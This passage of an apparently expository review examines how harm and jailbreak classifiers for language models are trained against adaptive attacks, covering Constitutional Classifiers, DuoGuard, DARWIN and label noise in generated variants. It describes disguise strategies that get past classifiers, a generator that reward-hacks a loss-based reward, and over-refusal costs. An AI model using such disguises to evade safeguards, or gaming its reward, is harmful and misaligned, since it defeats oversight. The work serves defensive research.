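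They also reused a sample of the prompts that people had written against the prototype. These succeeded about 14% of the time against a language model with safety training but no classifiers, and 0.5% of the time with the prototype's two classifiers. Even fewer succeeded against classifiers built by the improved method, which refused about 1.74% of production traffic. That result is encouraging, but the participants had written their prompts to beat the prototype, and might have found other weaknesses if they had attacked the improved classifiers.

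### Gains that did not come from new attacks

The January 2026 version described earlier, from Cunningham and colleagues, kept the same approach to training data but changed how the classifiers were used. Its first improvement was to score each response together with its prompt, using the existing prompt classifier with no special training for the new task. If this classifier was harder to break, that was because it received more text, not because it was trained on better attacks.

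The second change saved computing power by running a lightweight classifier on every exchange and a more computationally demanding one only on suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the lightweight classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations. The protected model already computes those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

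The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals of production traffic | Computing cost, relative to the old pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Prompt and response scored together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
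| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The last three rows are too similar to rank by robustness. Together, they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, whereas the old system's rate would have produced about 19. The combined result is more convincing than any one row, but the protected models differed, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. The reduction in cost is much clearer than any improvement in robustness.

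Testers in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A lack of successful attacks in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence about what better-equipped attackers could do.

The probe results are also relevant to the problem of shared errors in a committee of models. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier let fewer attacks through than combining two classifiers. The probe and the classifiers had all learned from similar data, so their errors seem to have overlapped less because the probe reads a different kind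 of input. Cunningham and colleagues used the test set to tune the weight given to each score, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, though equal weights did almost as well.

This test used only attacks by people whose exchanges were not in the classifiers' training data. This guards against the problem Vidgen and colleagues found, where a classifier learns the habits of particular writers.

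For future work, the paper lists automated red-teaming and training data that better represents production traffic. Automated red-teaming would make more use of attacks written by models. The more representative data would resemble the labelled production samples OpenAI used, which improved its moderation classifier far more than synthetic examples did.

### A generator that learns from the classifier's mistakes

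Deng and colleagues let their classifier, DuoGuard, influence the attacks directly. In the minimax contest described earlier, the generator's reward for a new text $\tilde{x}$ with correct label $y$ is DuoGuard's loss on that text, $-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})$. The reward is about 0.11 if DuoGuard gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

The penalty for moving away from the reference version of the generator limits how far it can chase this reward. For a given classifier, the generator's best response is

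$$p_\phi(\tilde{x}\mid x,y)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{x}\mid x,y)\;p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})^{-1/\beta}}{Z(x,y)},$$

where $x$ is the original text and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The generator writes a text more often if the classifier handles it badly, and a smaller $\beta$ makes this effect stronger.

Suppose the reference generator turns a request for the biscuit recipe into a plain rewording 90% of the time and into the shopping question 10% of the time. The classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the rewording and 0.1 for the shopping question. The best response is to write each half the time with $\beta=1$, and to write the shopping question 90% of the time with $\beta=0.5$. But if the reference generator never writes in Welsh, the best response never does either, however badly the classifier handles Welsh.

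For each labelled text, the generator writes eight new ones in a chosen language. The researchers instruct it to keep the original label, harmful or safe. To check the labels, the untrained version of the generator rates how harmful each new text is, from 1 to 5. The researchers discard texts whose rating conflicts with the original label, along with refusals and texts whose length has changed too much. They add the remaining texts to the classifier's training set only if the classifier mislabels them. They then use direct preference optimization to train the generator to prefer such texts to those that the classifier labels correctly.

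Adding only misclassified texts keeps the training set small and focuses it on the classifier's weaknesses, but Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that it may discard useful examples. It also favours mislabelled texts, because a variant that has lost its harmful intent keeps the original's harmful label and counts as an error when the classifier correctly passes it. The harm rating should remove some of these variants, but the model that gives the rating is an earlier version of the one that wrote them.

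The generator is also instructed to write a new text on a similar subject that suits speakers of the target language, so the generated texts are not mainly disguises. English made up 81% of the two million original texts, and the researchers wanted to fill the gap in French, German and Spanish. Those three languages accounted for about 86% of the texts generated in the first round.

### DuoGuard's results and missing controls

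On six English test sets, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of DuoGuard had an average F1 of 74.9, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. DuoGuard led by 43 points on RTP-LX, a test of toxic language, and by 16 points on each of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, whose training sets were part of its training data. It trailed by 6 points on XSTest, which includes safe prompts that sound dangerous, and by 8 points on OpenAI's moderation set.

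Deng and colleagues tested the effects of language and of repeated rounds. Before generating any text, they added French to the English training data, which raised F1 on a French translation of OpenAI's set from 51.3 to 65.2. Scores also rose by 7.4 points in Spanish and 12.9 in German, although the classifier had not trained on either language. With generated data, the three non-English languages improved most in the first round, and their scores were almost equal by the second.

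These experiments don't show that training the generator helped. The first round of generated text comes from a generator that has not yet learned from the classifier, and this text also makes the mix of languages much more even, so a generator that stayed fixed might have done just as well. Deng and colleagues did not run the natural control, which is to keep the generator fixed for both rounds and compare the resulting classifiers.

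They also used the data generated against the 0.5-billion-parameter classifier to train two others, which reached English averages of 75.7 and 76.2. If the data helped mainly by exposing the weaknesses of one classifier, it might be expected to help others less. Different classifiers may share many weaknesses, but it's also possible that any reasonable multilingual data would have worked.

Whether the generator needs to be retrained as the classifier changes matters because retraining adds time to each round. Each round took about 48 hours to generate text, 16 hours to train the generator and 10 hours to train the classifier. A fixed generator would save the 16 hours and could produce the next batch before the classifier finished training.

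### The limits of the convergence theorem

Besides players that can adopt any probability distribution, Deng and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that there are only finitely many possible texts. The classifier must always give each label a probability of at least $\gamma$, and every possible generated text must have an overall probability of at least $\alpha$. A further constant, $\delta$, is a lower bound on $Z$. Convergence then follows if

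$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{1+1/\beta}}<1.$$

The authors note that a large enough $\beta$ satisfies this condition, and their own definitions imply how large it has to be. If there are $N$ possible texts, $\alpha$ cannot exceed $1/N$, because the probabilities sum to 1. With two labels, $\gamma$ cannot exceed ½. The constant $\delta$ cannot exceed $\gamma^{-1/\beta}$, the largest possible value of $Z$. Substituting these limits gives

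$$\beta>8N.$$

Even with only 1,000 possible texts, $\beta$ would have to exceed 8,000 to meet the theorem's condition. The researchers used 0.01 when they trained the generator. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may still converge at that value, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

In the cases the theorem covers, the generator also hardly responds to the classifier, which makes the contest almost pointless. Suppose $\beta$ is 8,000 and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 0.001 for one text and almost 1 for another. The generator's best response would raise the first text's probability relative to the second by less than 0.1%.

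A theorem with a weaker condition would still cover only this generator's attacks. The objective includes only texts that the generator can write, so if it cannot write Welsh, training could converge while the classifier missed every harmful request in Welsh. Even on the generator's own texts, the classifier may make many errors at equilibrium, for example if similar texts come from both harmful and harmless originals.

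Deng and colleagues showed that DuoGuard does well for its size on ordinary tests in four languages, but they did not measure how often attacks succeed against it.

### An attacker that changes with the classifier

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026) comes closest to testing whether attacks should adapt as the classifier changes. Its attacker starts with 50 kinds of disguise and expands them to 200 during training. It uses the current classifier's decisions to choose among them and to develop new ones. The language model that writes the prompts does not change.

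The classifier starts as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and goes through 20 rounds of further training. In each round, the attacker takes harmful and harmless prompts and tries up to 20 times to disguise each one so that the classifier mislabels it. A successful version is kept, or the last attempt if none succeeds, so unlike DuoGuard, the classifier also trains on some failed attacks. Another language model, Gemma 4, discards disguised prompts whose task or correct label has changed. The rest keep the label of the original prompt.

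The classifier trains on the disguised prompt $\tilde{x}$ and the original $x$ together, with the loss

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})-\lambda\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The second term is meant to preserve performance on undisguised prompts. Qi and colleagues set $\lambda=1$, which gives the two terms equal weight. Each round uses only 500 examples: 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless prompts, and the undisguised original of each.

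After a total of 10,000 training examples, average recall on nine sets of harmful prompts was 95.0%, compared with 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard. The largest gain was on S-Eval, a general safety test, where recall rose from 52% to 90%. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared, it rose from 80.4% to 95.2%. Some of the difference may come from the test conditions, because the researchers let Qwen3Guard answer only "safe" or "unsafe", although its developers had also trained it to answer "controversial".

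The comparisons with four other versions are more informative. The researchers matched the number of examples and the attack budget for these versions. The table includes results on attack families that they kept out of training.

| How the training attacks were produced | Average recall | Attack success on held-out families |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, from the final 200 disguises | 89.6% | – |
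| New attacks each round, fixed set of 100 disguises | 90.3% | – |
| New attacks each round, fixed set of 200 disguises | 92.5% | – |
| Growing set, without feedback from the current classifier | 91.7% | 38% |
| Growing set, with feedback | 95.0% | 26% |
| Fixed set of 50 disguises | – | 49% |

The first and third rows use the same 200 disguises. Writing new attacks against the current classifier, instead of training on a fixed dataset, raised recall by 2.9 points. The full method added another 2.5 points. A set that grew without feedback did slightly worse than one with all 200 disguises from the start, so growing the set seems to help only when combined with feedback from the current classifier.

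These differences are large enough to matter in practice, because missed prompts fell from 10.4% with fixed data to 5.0% with the full method. But the paper lists a single random seed and gives no confidence intervals. It also doesn't report how many harmless prompts each of the four other versions blocked, so some of the gain in recall may come from a stricter classifier. A fair comparison would set each version's threshold to give the same false positive rate.

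### Attack families left out of training

The held-out test comes closer to measuring whether a classifier can resist a disguise it hasn't seen. Qi and colleagues reserved 30 disguises that differed from the training disguises in method as well as wording. They applied these to harmful requests that were also absent from training, removed close duplicates with software and by hand, and kept only attacks that preserved the harmful intent.

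The classifier saved when the attacker had 50 disguises missed 54% of these attacks, and the one saved at 200 disguises missed 26%. Neither had trained on these families, so some of what the classifier learned from other disguises must have transferred, unless it had just become stricter. The final miss rate without feedback was 38%, which suggests that the feedback helped with unfamiliar disguises too.

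The 49% for the fixed set of 50 disguises is a less useful comparison. That set was smaller and didn't grow, and either difference could explain its poor result. The fixed set of 200 would have been a better control, but the paper doesn't give its result on the held-out families.

This test is still easier than facing a real attacker. The researchers who built the training attacks also chose the test attacks and decided how to divide attacks into families. They wrote the test set once and did not adapt it to any classifier. With a failure rate of 26% on these fixed attacks, an attacker who could try several disguises would often get through.

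The paper's other tests show that a classifier can catch nearly all direct requests and still almost always fail against an attacker that adapts. The original Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of the prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set of harmful requests, when they were undisguised. With up to 60 tries per request, the attacker got past it on 99.7% of HarmBench requests.

Qi and colleagues also ran attackers saved at different stages of training against classifiers saved at different stages. Later classifiers were better at resisting earlier attackers, which suggests that later training had not undone the earlier training. Later attackers also did better against earlier classifiers. The attacker with 150 disguises, for example, succeeded 84% of the time against the classifier from the 50-disguise stage. The researchers conclude that new attacks keep exposing weaknesses, so training has to continue.

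### Harmless prompts need disguises too

If every disguised text in the training data is harmful, the disguise becomes a surface feature that predicts harm. For example, if the bakery trains its classifier on hundreds of recipe requests written as shopping questions but on no innocent shopping questions, the classifier may learn to flag anyone who asks what to buy. To prevent this, the training data should also include innocent questions such as "I'm making sandwiches for eight tonight. Which of your loaves should I put in my bag, and how many?"

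Qi and colleagues tested this directly by removing parts of the harmless data. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that passed. PIQA contains everyday questions about the physical world, and JBB-Benign tests whether classifiers block acceptable requests.

| Training data | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts, both disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless prompts without disguises | 81.5% | 59.0% |
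| No harmless prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Recall on harmful prompts rose in both reduced versions, so a developer who measured only recall would have concluded that removing the harmless prompts helped. The researchers suggest that the reduced versions may just filter more cautiously.

The false alarms extend to plain prompts, such as PIQA's questions. The share of these that the classifier blocked rose from 1.2% to 18.5% when the harmless training prompts had no disguises. The classifier seems to have become more likely to block prompts in general, in addition to any association it learned between disguise and harm. If 0.1% of prompts in real traffic were harmful and the classifier caught 95% of them, the same rise in the false positive rate would reduce the share of alarms that are correct from 7.3% to 0.5%.

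Other projects also use harmless examples to limit false alarms, though none so clearly isolates the effect of disguising them. The prototype of Constitutional Classifiers was trained on altered versions of both harmless and harmful texts, and Sharma and colleagues regard the list of permitted content as essential for avoiding needless refusals. The small edits in Vidgen and colleagues' study served a similar purpose. The lack of difficult harmless examples may help explain the false alarms in Dinan and colleagues' study.

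It's less clear how many disguised harmless prompts a developer needs. Qi and colleagues used nine for every disguised harmful prompt and did not report trying other ratios. Even with so many, their final classifier blocked 20% of the acceptable requests in JBB-Benign.

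## How selection and adversarial generation help and harm each other

Developers can combine the two techniques by having a language model write new variants and then selecting which ones to check and train on. The generator can supply disguises that no user has sent yet, and selection saves people from checking thousands of variants that the classifier already handles. But when the classifier disagrees with the label a variant inherited from the original text, the variant may be a real attack that the classifier missed or a harmless text with the wrong label. Selection picks out both, and the share of wrong labels among the selected variants grows as the classifier improves.

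### The combined loop

A typical version has five steps:

1. A language model rewrites labelled texts, and each variant inherits the label of its original.
2. The current classifier, or a committee of classifiers, scores every variant.
3. The developer selects variants on which the classifier has a high loss or the committee disagrees.
4. People or other models check the labels of the selected variants.
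5. The developer adds these variants to the training set, retrains the classifier and returns to step 1.

An early precursor, *Generative Adversarial Active Learning* (Zhu and Bento, 2017), used a generator to produce images that a classifier was uncertain about. People then labelled the images, so no image inherited a label. Developers of harm classifiers often generate more text than people can label, so they rely on inherited labels for much of it.

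The bakery could use the loop to generate 1,000 shopping questions about its biscuit before any customer asks one. If the classifier already flags 900 of them, annotators can concentrate on the other 100.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that selection can shrink a generated training set without making it worse. The researchers work on a guard model sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. For each new threat, language models write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. The current guard model judges every example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guard model is wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The researchers keep all the hard examples and some of the easy ones.

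They tested this on requests for help with gambling, which the guard model had not learned to block, and on harmful requests disguised as role-play.

| Examples kept | Gambling: number | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: number | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| Hard and some easy | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |

The mixed set did about as well as the full one with 32% to 44% fewer examples. The hard examples alone did much worse, probably because the guard model's errors were mostly of one kind. The model had caught only 43% of the harmful gambling requests, so most of the hard gambling examples were harmful. Training on those alone produced a false positive rate of 8.8%, compared with 1.5% for the mixed set. On role-play, the guard model had flagged 67% of harmless requests, so the hard examples were mostly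 harmless, and a model trained only on them missed more attacks.

Ming and colleagues did not test a random subset of the same size, so 2,500 examples chosen in any balanced way might have been enough. The result still shows that a developer who keeps only the hardest variants can lose a lot of accuracy even when the labels are sound.

### Why wrong labels collect in the selected set

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 variants of harmful prompts and 50 of them lose their harmful intent. One of the 50 might be "What should I put in my shopping bag for a picnic?" Because all 1,000 variants inherit the label "harmful", 5% of the labels are wrong.

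A classifier that labels 90% of each class correctly misses 95 of the 950 harmful variants and passes 45 of the 50 harmless ones. It therefore disagrees with the inherited label on 140 variants, and the inherited label is wrong on 45 of these (32%). The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger classifier.

| Classifier's accuracy | Harmful variants it misses | Harmless variants it passes | Wrong labels among the selected |
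|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 285 | 35 | 11% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 98% | 19 | 49 | 72% |

In general, if a share $e$ of the inherited labels is wrong and the classifier has accuracy $a$ on both classes, the share of wrong labels among the selected variants is

$$\frac{ea}{ea+(1-e)(1-a)}.$$

This equals one half when $a=1-e$, that is, when the classifier is as accurate as the labels. If the classifier improves further, most of the "errors" that selection finds are errors in the labels. Retraining on them would teach the bakery's classifier to block questions about picnics. If the originals were harmless and some rewrites became harmful, the classifier would learn to allow the harmful rewrites.

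The calculation assumes that the classifier does equally well on both classes, but this is often untrue for a new disguise. A classifier that missed half the genuine attacks and correctly passed 90% of the harmless variants would pass 475 attacks and 45 harmless texts, so only 9% of the selected labels would be wrong. The problem is therefore mildest when an attack family is new and worst when a developer keeps generating variants of a family that the classifier has largely learned.

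Loss can't separate hard, correctly labelled variants from mislabelled ones. If the classifier scores a text labelled "harmful" at 0.02, its loss is 3.9 whether the text is a mislabelled question about picnics or item C, the jailbreak that every model missed. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) showed this with datasets in which the researchers controlled how hard the examples were and how many labels were wrong. Raising either increased the loss and lowered the model's confidence. The paper warns that a developer who removes high-loss examples to get rid of wrong labels may also remove correctly labelled hard ones.

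### How common wrong labels are

The 5% in the example is only an illustration, and the real rate of label changes depends on how freely the generator rewrites. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, found much higher rates when they built a health-advice detector at IBM. They gave a language model a text, asked it for a question that the text might answer, and then had it write a new answer to that question. When the original texts contained health advice, only 18% of the new texts from one dataset and 54% from another still did. A careful paraphrase should change the label much less often, because this method regenerates the whole text. But jailbreak generators also make large changes, for example when they turn a direct request into a story.

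*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard model for responses, reports a review of 3,107 cases in which an intermediate version of the model disagreed with benchmark labels. About 67% were genuine model errors. Wrong labels accounted for 19% and differences between the benchmarks' policies and the project's own policy for 18%, with some cases assigned to two causes. The model was therefore correct under the project's policy in about a third of the cases. This is close to the 32% in the worked example, though that figure concerns inherited labels rather than benchmark labels.

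The project removed these cases and generated new training data from the genuine errors, but average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The paper attributes part of the shortfall to differences between the models that wrote the texts, since a classifier can learn to predict the label from a generator's style. Some of the errors came from the same six benchmarks, so even this small gain may be partly due to training on data derived from the test sets.

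Hard examples are not always mislabelled. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studied the data that developers use to teach language models which answers people prefer. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of examples did not prevent the drop in performance that those examples caused, so the paper concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. This result makes it unlikely that most of the labels were wrong, but a sizeable minority could still have been, because flipping every label would also have corrupted the correct ones.

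### What wrong labels do to robustness

Adversarial training commonly gives a changed input the same label as the original. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, which studies small numerical changes to inputs, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that this label often no longer fits. They link the mismatch to robust overfitting, in which a model becomes less robust to new attacks as training continues.

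An ordinary test set may not reveal the damage done by wrong labels. In a simple image task with two classes, *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that errors on attacked images rose sharply as the share of wrong labels increased, while errors on ordinary images rose much more slowly. It also found that stopping training early, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, reduced the damage. Jailbreaks change a text far more than these attacks change an image, so the effects may differ in size for harm classifiers. A developer could still add thousands of mislabelled variants, see almost no change on the usual benchmark and end up with a classifier that is easier to fool.

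### Apple's attempt to select hard but learnable examples

Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, tried to separate useful hard examples from bad labels by their loss. Working at Apple, they trained a small classifier with 300 million parameters and used it to guide a generator with 7 billion:

1. Train the classifier on prompts from three public datasets.
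2. Compute its loss on every training example.
3. Exclude the 20% of examples with the highest loss, as likely outliers.
4. From the rest, keep the examples whose loss is above the dataset's average.
5. Train the generator on these examples and have it write 10,000 new prompts.
6. Train the classifier further on the new prompts.

The researchers chose the 20% cut-off as a rule of thumb and describe the remaining examples as "hard but learnable". In the worked example, the cut-off would remove 200 of the 1,000 variants. These would include all 140 conflicts, because the loss is always higher when the classifier's prediction differs from the label than when it matches. This would remove the 45 wrong labels that caused conflicts, but also all 95 attacks that the classifier missed. The classifier would already get the remaining "hard" examples right, only with less confidence.

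The same thing happens whenever the classifier disagrees with fewer than 20% of the labels. A weaker classifier would leave some of the examples it misclassifies in the data. At 70% accuracy, it would disagree with 320 labels, and 120 of those examples would remain after the cut.

Ilin and colleagues also cleaned their training data with a more refined version of this idea. They changed the training objective to

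$$J = L_n - H(L),$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on an example and $H(L)$ is the entropy of the way the loss is spread over the examples in a batch. The second term pushes the losses into separate clusters. On the WildGuard training set this produced a distinct third cluster with very high loss, which the researchers removed as anomalies. It gives the developer a natural place to cut, but a jailbreak that differs enough from everything else in the training data could still fall into the discarded cluster.

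This cleaning raised F1 on all four test sets, for example from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat and from 0.83 to 0.87 on WildGuard. But the area under the precision-recall curve fell slightly on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set.

### When the generator is rewarded for loss

The researchers then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's loss as the reward. They hoped it would learn to write more difficult prompts, but it often wrote unsafe prompts when asked for safe ones, and vice versa. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

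Suppose the generator has to write a safe prompt. If it writes a safe prompt that confuses the classifier, so that the classifier gives the label "safe" a probability of 0.5, its reward is 0.69. If it writes a blatantly harmful prompt instead, and the classifier correctly gives "safe" a probability of 0.01, its reward is 4.6. The generator can therefore get the most reward by writing prompts that contradict their assigned label, and this reward grows as the classifier becomes more accurate.

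One supposedly safe prompt asked how to manipulate people's beliefs. Others were harmless but vague, such as a request to be shown how to do something. The researchers noticed the problem only when they read the generated text. They also found that less constrained forms of reinforcement learning could make the generator collapse into strings of repeated words and symbols. A penalty for moving too far from the earlier generator helps prevent this, but it doesn't ensure that each text fits its label. DuoGuard's generator receives a similar reward, so its separate harm rating is important.

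The results on ToxicChat were mixed after the first stage and worse after the reinforcement learning.

| Training data | F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned public data | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| With prompts from the tuned generator | 0.572 | 0.783 |
| After one round of rewards for loss | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| After two rounds | 0.470 | 0.694 |

Tuning the generator on the selected examples lowered the classifier's F1 but raised its area under the curve. Only F1 depends on the decision threshold, so the additional training probably improved the classifier's ranking of prompts but shifted its scores. A new threshold might have recovered the lost F1. After two rounds of rewards, both measures were below their starting point, so a new threshold alone would be unlikely to restore the classifier's performance.

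On the other test sets, F1 was 0.020 to 0.035 higher with the tuned generator. One of these sets was HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Ilin and colleagues did not compare the tuned generator with the same generator before tuning, so it is hard to know how much selecting hard examples contributed.

These are all ordinary benchmarks. The adversarial prompts in ToxicChat and WildGuard don't test resistance to unfamiliar attacks, because both datasets also supplied training data. The paper claims that its framework makes classifiers more resilient to attacks, but it didn't test them on a type of attack left out of training or against an attacker who could adapt to their decisions.

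### Predicting when a rewrite changes the label

An earlier combined method, described in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023), predicts the labels of the counterfactuals it generates. A counterfactual here is a version of a sentence with one feature changed, for example by adding a negation or replacing a word. One of the paper's tasks was deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Adding "supposed to be" to a sentence that calls a film great can turn praise into a complaint, so the original label may be wrong for the new sentence.

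Their method works as follows:

1. Generate counterfactuals and select those on which the model is most uncertain, using a mutual-information score.
2. Have people label a small number of them.
3. Train a second classifier on pairs of sentences. It receives the original, its label, the new sentence and the main classifier's predictions for both, and predicts the new sentence's label.
4. Use the second classifier to label the remaining counterfactuals, and train the main classifier on all of them.

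The researchers used 1,000 counterfactuals, of which people labelled 100. They compared several ways of labelling the other 900, including inherited labels and self-labels, which are the main classifier's own predictions. The inherited labels already accounted for negation by reversing the original label. The table averages the reported error rates over eight kinds of counterfactual and over six sets of reviews from other sources.

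| Training counterfactuals | Errors on new counterfactuals | Errors on other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| Only the 100 with human labels | 5.0% | – |
| 900 more with inherited labels | 7.3% | 14.3% |
| 900 more with self-labels | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| 900 more with pairwise labels, no active selection | – | 11.2% |
| 900 more with pairwise labels, active selection | 1.9% | 9.6% |

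Adding 900 examples with inherited labels or self-labels made the classifier worse than training on the 100 human-labelled examples alone. On other reviews, both kinds of label also gave slightly worse results than using no counterfactuals. With better labels, the same number of examples greatly improved the classifier, and active selection improved it further. This is the clearest evidence here that selection and generation can help each other, and that the benefit depends on the labels.

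The gains were smaller on unfamiliar changes. When the researchers withheld one kind of counterfactual from both classifiers, the average error rate on that kind was 9.4%, about half the rate without any counterfactuals but five times the rate when both classifiers had trained on every kind. The pairwise classifier can also mislabel new examples, and Balashankar and colleagues acknowledge not controlling for this. They tested sentiment and question matching, with no one trying to fool the classifier, so the method's value for jailbreak variants is still uncertain.

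### Ways to deal with wrong labels

In the worked example, a classifier with 90% accuracy has selected 95 attacks that it missed and 45 harmless variants wrongly labelled "harmful". The table compares what remains labelled "harmful" after each of the main remedies, using invented error rates for the judges.

| Remedy | Missed attacks kept | Wrong labels kept | Share of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
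| None | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| Drop the 20% of variants with the highest loss | 0 | 0 | – |
| Judge that is right 80% of the time, independently of the classifier | 76 | 9 | 11% |
| Judge that overlooks 60% of the same attacks | 38 | 9 | 19% |
| Accurate human review | 95 | 0 | 0% |

The concentration of errors that makes automatic training risky also helps human review. People who check 140 conflicts find 45 of the 50 wrong labels, whereas 140 random checks would find about seven. With the 98% classifier, they find 49 in 68 checks. Selection therefore helps most when people label the selected texts.

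*ShieldGemma* follows this approach because a generator prompted for a policy violation doesn't always produce one. It later swapped identity terms in labelled texts, such as one nationality for another, and gave the new versions the original labels after a human audit.

People can still mislabel disguised text they don't understand, and a soft label is better than a forced answer where the policy leaves room for judgement. Reviewing only the variants where the classifier's output conflicts with the inherited label also misses the five harmless variants that the classifier wrongly flags, because their inherited label is "harmful" too.

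Independent model judges cost less than human reviewers, but they can discard the most valuable attacks. Ilin and colleagues had several language models vote on each generated text. They removed a text if the models confidently contradicted its label, or if it was labelled unsafe and the models did not recognise it as unsafe. A jailbreak that fools both the classifier and the judges would therefore never enter the training data. The developer might not notice the loss, because the remaining labels would look correct. When judges reject a variant labelled harmful, sending it to a person would be safer than deleting it.

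An intent check gives the judge a more specific question. For each new threat, Ming and colleagues' security team defines the boundary between harmful and acceptable requests. A language model turns this definition into separate rules for checking texts labelled harmful and those labelled harmless. For gambling, the rules distinguish advice on how to bet from academic discussion or warnings. When the generator rewrites requests in classical Chinese, the researchers use some kinds of framing sparingly because too much can "wash out the seed's harmful intent". They discard any result that a reader could reasonably take for a discussion of history or literature. Discarding these texts keeps the labels cleaner, but real attackers may write in the same ambiguous way.

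Ming and colleagues check labels before they select hard examples, so the check covers the whole batch. Even a good check misses some errors, and selection then concentrates them. Suppose the check removed 45 of the 50 harmless variants and no attacks. Only 0.5% of the remaining labels would be wrong, but a classifier with 98% accuracy would disagree with the labels of about 24 variants, five of them mislabelled. About a fifth of the selected labels would therefore be wrong, so human review would still be useful.

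Clustering can spread human labels over more texts. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues grouped similar texts, had a person label only the text at the centre of each cluster, and gave that label to the rest of the cluster. In samples from three datasets, 87.5% to 100% of the resulting labels were correct. With this method, a generated text takes its label from a neighbour instead of from the text it was generated from. The method may mislabel a jailbreak that falls in a cluster of harmless texts.

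Filters that remove outliers have the opposite weakness, because they discard attacks that look unusual. Besides the loss cut-off, Ilin and colleagues tried keeping only synthetic texts whose embeddings were close to those of real ToxicChat examples. F1 on ToxicChat rose to 0.77, from 0.55 with an unfiltered set of a million texts. Matching the target data therefore improved results on that data, but the same filter could remove every Welsh variant if the real examples were all in English. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) proposes tracking the model's confidence during training to distinguish hard examples with correct labels from mislabelled ones. This may keep some genuine attacks that a single loss score would discard, though the method was not designed for harm classifiers.

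Adding a random share of variants keeps some easy examples in the training set and makes it less skewed. It also dilutes the wrong labels without correcting them. The 860 variants that were not selected contain only five wrong labels, so adding 140 of those variants at random to the 140 selected ones would reduce the share of wrong labels from 32% to about 16%, while the number of wrong labels would rise from 45 to about 46. A random sample is more useful for checking the generator. If people normally find ten wrong labels in 200 random variants but find 30 in 200 after the generator's latest update, the developer can look for reward hacking before retraining the classifier.

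## Updating a classifier as attacks change

A harm classifier's training data end on a certain date, but people keep inventing and sharing jailbreaks, so its recall tends to fall after release. Developers retrain it on recent prompts, and they have to decide how often, which prompts to use and who should label them. In a test on ten months of jailbreaks from 2023, a classifier retrained every week on its own labels did as well as one retrained on human labels. But those jailbreaks changed slowly, and the same classifier missed about 90% of attacks of an unfamiliar kind.

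### Ten months of jailbreaks

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreak templates, which are reusable texts with a gap for any harmful request. For each day, the researchers drew ten templates from a total of 76, favouring those with many votes, to imitate novices, and those whose votes were rising fast, to imitate people who follow the latest attacks. They filled each gap with a different harmful request. About 900 more jailbreaks came from forums such as Reddit and Discord, and the benign prompts came from WildChat.

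A classifier with 3 billion parameters was trained on the first month of data and run on the other nine months without retraining. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Its confidence on the hardest jailbreaks declined gradually, which suggests that new templates mostly resembled older ones.

The votes stand in for real usage, so the dataset simulates attack traffic instead of recording it. Each JailbreakChat template also appears about 40 times on average, so after a template's first week, a classifier that retrains weekly will often have trained on the same template with a different request inserted. This makes the later copies easy to detect.

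### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

To avoid paying for new labels, Piet and colleagues used self-labels:

1. Train the classifier on a month of prompts with human labels.
2. Use it to label every prompt that arrives in the following week.
3. Add those prompts and labels to all the earlier training data.
4. Retrain the classifier and return to step 2.

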